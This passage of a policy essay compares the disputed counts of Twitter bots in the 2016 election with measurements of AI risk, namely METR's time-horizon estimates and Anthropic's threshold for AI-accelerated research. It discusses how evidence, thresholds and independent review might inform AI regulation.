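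Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers do their work, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including a public register of advanced models, risk assessments by independent outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

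The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that prove useless or unnecessary, and governments that wait may be unprepared for serious harm. The dilemma doesn't favour acting first, though people who want early action often cite it.

Twitter fits the complaint about selective disclosure very well. It told the public that academic counts were wrong but withheld the data that could have shown by how much. A process rule for bots might have required each large platform to let an outside auditor draw a random sample of accounts every year, judge them using sign-in records, and publish the auditor's error rate. Such a rule would have cost little and restricted nobody's speech. The failed Bots Research Act of 2018 came closest to it.

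The comparison with tobacco fits less well. Twitter had a commercial reason to play down bots, so its objections could look like an industry sowing doubt. But it was right that detectors mistake people for bots. Gallwitz and Kreil also demanded proof, asking for lists of accounts, and the debate improved when one team supplied a list. These examples show that Green goes too far in saying "always".

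One of the 15 rules, labeling AI-generated content, also deserves more caution than Casper and colleagues show. They class it as a process rule and regard the burdens of such rules as light. Bot labels looked just as harmless until lawyers pointed out that they could hurt satirists and anonymous critics. A visible notice that a writer must attach to a post raises most of the same problems, though a watermark in a file's metadata raises few.

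### Rules that do not wait for the number

Legislators can sometimes avoid arguing over the size of a risk by choosing rules that would be sensible whether it is large or small. Casper and colleagues describe their 15 rules as "risk-agnostic" for this reason. California's ban on using bots to deceive buyers and voters passes that test, and so does Twitter's rule against posting the same text from several accounts. But a rule can do no harm however common bots are and still achieve nothing, which may be true of California's.

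Another way is to settle in advance which measurement will trigger which action. Some AI companies do this voluntarily. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Two conditions must hold:

1. The company observes or expects that its AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
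2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing the research, and not to extra computing power or other inputs.

The words "expects" and "plausibly" allow the threshold to apply before there is proof. Setting the threshold early also stops people from deciding what a number means after they have seen it. Before 2018 no legislature had said what share of automated accounts would justify a duty on platforms, so 15 percent sounded alarming mainly because it was higher than people expected.

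However, a threshold is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. Suppose a law had required platforms to act once bots passed 10 percent of active accounts. Varol and colleagues' estimates fell above or below 10 percent depending on their training data, so their choice of data would have decided whether the law applied. A company can also change a threshold it set for itself. The blogger Mowshowitz predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that AI companies will do so when they cross one and nothing bad happens.

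### Six questions for a risk figure

The failures of the bot counts suggest questions to ask about any such figure. These questions are useful only if they can separate better measurements from worse ones, so it helps to test them on a number that is now influential in debates about AI.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models and publishes their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

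Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR produced the version that preceded this update:

1. METR wrote 228 tasks, nearly all to do with software, each with a program that marks the result as a success or a failure.
2. Engineers attempted each task against the clock, typically about four of them. METR averaged the times of those who succeeded.
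3. Each AI model attempted each task several times on its own.
4. METR fitted a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

In its simplest form, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects how able the model is, and β is how steeply its chances fall with length. At even odds the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

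| Question | 400,000 bots in the 2016 election debate | METR's time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| What does the figure count? | Accounts scoring above 0.5 among the 50,000 busiest, scaled up to 2.8 million | Length of mostly software tasks that a model completes half the time |
| What is the ground truth? | Resemblance to spam accounts collected by 2011 | Timed human attempts and automatic marking, with estimated times for many long tasks |
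| What is the error rate? | Unknown for the accounts counted | Published ranges, some very wide |
| Are the data open? | Tweets were, but nobody has checked a list of the flagged accounts | Earlier results are, some details about the people timed are not |
| Has an outsider re-measured it? | No | Outsiders have reanalysed the data but not repeated the tests |
| Does a proposed rule depend on it? | A duty to hunt for bots would have | No law does, but campaigners for a slowdown use it |

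METR's figure does better on nearly every row, though not by as much as its fame might suggest. It has the least ground truth for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 version that take people eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian count 29 percent of all human times as values supplied by an expert. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's own staff called that measurement extremely noisy. METR did publish the range, whereas Bessi and Ferrara gave none for their figure of 400,000.

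Because METR's data were open, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, could refit the curve to its results for 26 AI models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both jumps are tenfold. In their refit, some early models' horizons moved outside METR's published ranges. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

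*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), focuses on how long the tasks take humans. METR had ignored people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

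The important claim about time horizons concerns their growth, so an error by a factor of 2.3 matters less than it may seem. If every horizon is overestimated by that factor, the growth rate is still correct. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach any given horizon a little over four months later than estimated. The same error matters more for the bot claim, which was about a level, because a count 2.3 times too high turns 6 percent into 14.

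A bias that grows with task length would change the slope, though. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given the hardest tasks to stronger engineers, whose faster times would make the newest models' horizons look too short and the growth too slow. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the unreleased data needed to test this. If the estimated times for the longest tasks are too long, the newest models' horizons would instead look too long and the growth too fast.

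The more familiar problem is an unrepresentative sample. Bessi and Ferrara generalized from the busiest accounts to all accounts, and it is just as easy to generalize from tasks that a program can mark to all the work that people do. METR tested some of the work that such tasks leave out. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who had doubted that anyone can estimate the risk from human-level AI, welcomed the move to more open-ended tests. The November update also records progress on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may not last.

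People drop the caveats from this figure, as they did with the bot counts. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that researchers and businesspeople often share the chart on X and suggest that AI may soon replace many office workers. Newsroom America wrote that the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, but METR had put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so the figure is not the length of job it can be trusted with. It also doesn't measure how long the model can work.

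Even a perfect time horizon would measure what models can do, not what harm they cause. The bot alarm went wrong at a similar step, when people treated the number of posts as evidence that votes had changed. Anyone who uses METR's chart to argue for a particular law still has to explain how models' ability to complete longer tasks leads to the harm the law would prevent.

### An official figure that was too low

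An error in the other direction came the same month, August 2026, when Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic expressed less certainty in a private version that it let METR read. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

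In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two.

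METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to the company, estimated a speed-up of about two times, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The public part of its evidence is a composite of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of those scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

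The best available estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, with a range that extends well above and below it. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. It could do so because its policy uses the word "expects". A rule that required proof would have left the two sides arguing over an estimate of 1.97.

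This estimate does poorly on the six questions, even though careful people made it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors move faster. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment, as Twitter's investors had to trust the company's reviewers. The arrangement is still better than Twitter's, because an outside body saw the private figures, could name what it had to leave out, and publicly contradicted Anthropic.

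METR had shown the value of this access before. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk of Anthropic's models automating research to catastrophic effect was very low but found the evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and, when summarising it, had counted a missing answer as a "no". The bot alarm was also partly correct but weakly supported, because malicious bots did exist but the counts could not show how many.

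Independent forecasters had also guessed too low. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who looked only at released models could reasonably believe that the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear only with data on models that Anthropic used internally. Public data also misled outsiders about bots, but mostly by leading them to count too many.

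It is easy to overcorrect. Early in 2026, a forecaster predicted that AI time horizons would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, after METR put a new model at about 12 hours, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* described that forecast as too low. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, although it used different tasks.

We can't tell from a company's interests alone whether its figures are too high or too low. Twitter plainly gained from a low bot count, but Anthropic had mixed incentives. It was preparing to sell shares, and rapid progress might attract investors, while a speed-up past the threshold might bring stricter oversight. Anthropic's August wording was defensible because the central estimate was below two, but it left out the company's own doubt.

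### Where the comparison with bots fails

Only the owner of a Twitter account knows for certain whether it is a bot. Measuring what a released AI model can do is much easier than counting bots, because a tester can give the model the same task a hundred times and have the answers marked. This advantage shrinks for unreleased models. METR worked from records and interviews at Anthropic and never tried the company's unreleased models, so its position was closer to that of the academics who studied Twitter from outside.

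The consequences of delay also differ. Lawmakers who waited a year for a better bot count in 2018 would probably have lost little, since the surveys of Twitter users found no measurable effect of the Russian accounts on votes. But if AI models' time horizons grow tenfold a year, a study that takes a year to check describes models that newer ones have far surpassed. That favours permanent arrangements for measurement, with access agreed in advance, over a commission that starts work after an alarm.

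The worst outcomes also differ. A state can repeal a bad bot law, and voters can replace a politician whom bots helped to elect. Some of the harms that people fear from advanced AI could not be reversed, so even a small probability of them may justify stronger action than any bot count could. But that argument still depends on an estimate of the probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such estimates has force. Researchers could in principle check the bot counts against real accounts, but nobody can check the probability of an event that has never happened. People can, however, check for steps towards it, such as whether AI is speeding up research.

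Finally, the bot alarm is only one case, and it attracts attention because the bot counts were flawed. Casper and colleagues choose their cases, such as tobacco, acid rain and the ozone layer, because the early warnings were right. Neither the bot alarm nor those cases can show how often warnings about new technology are exaggerated. Estimating that would require a list of alarms compiled without regard to how each one ended.
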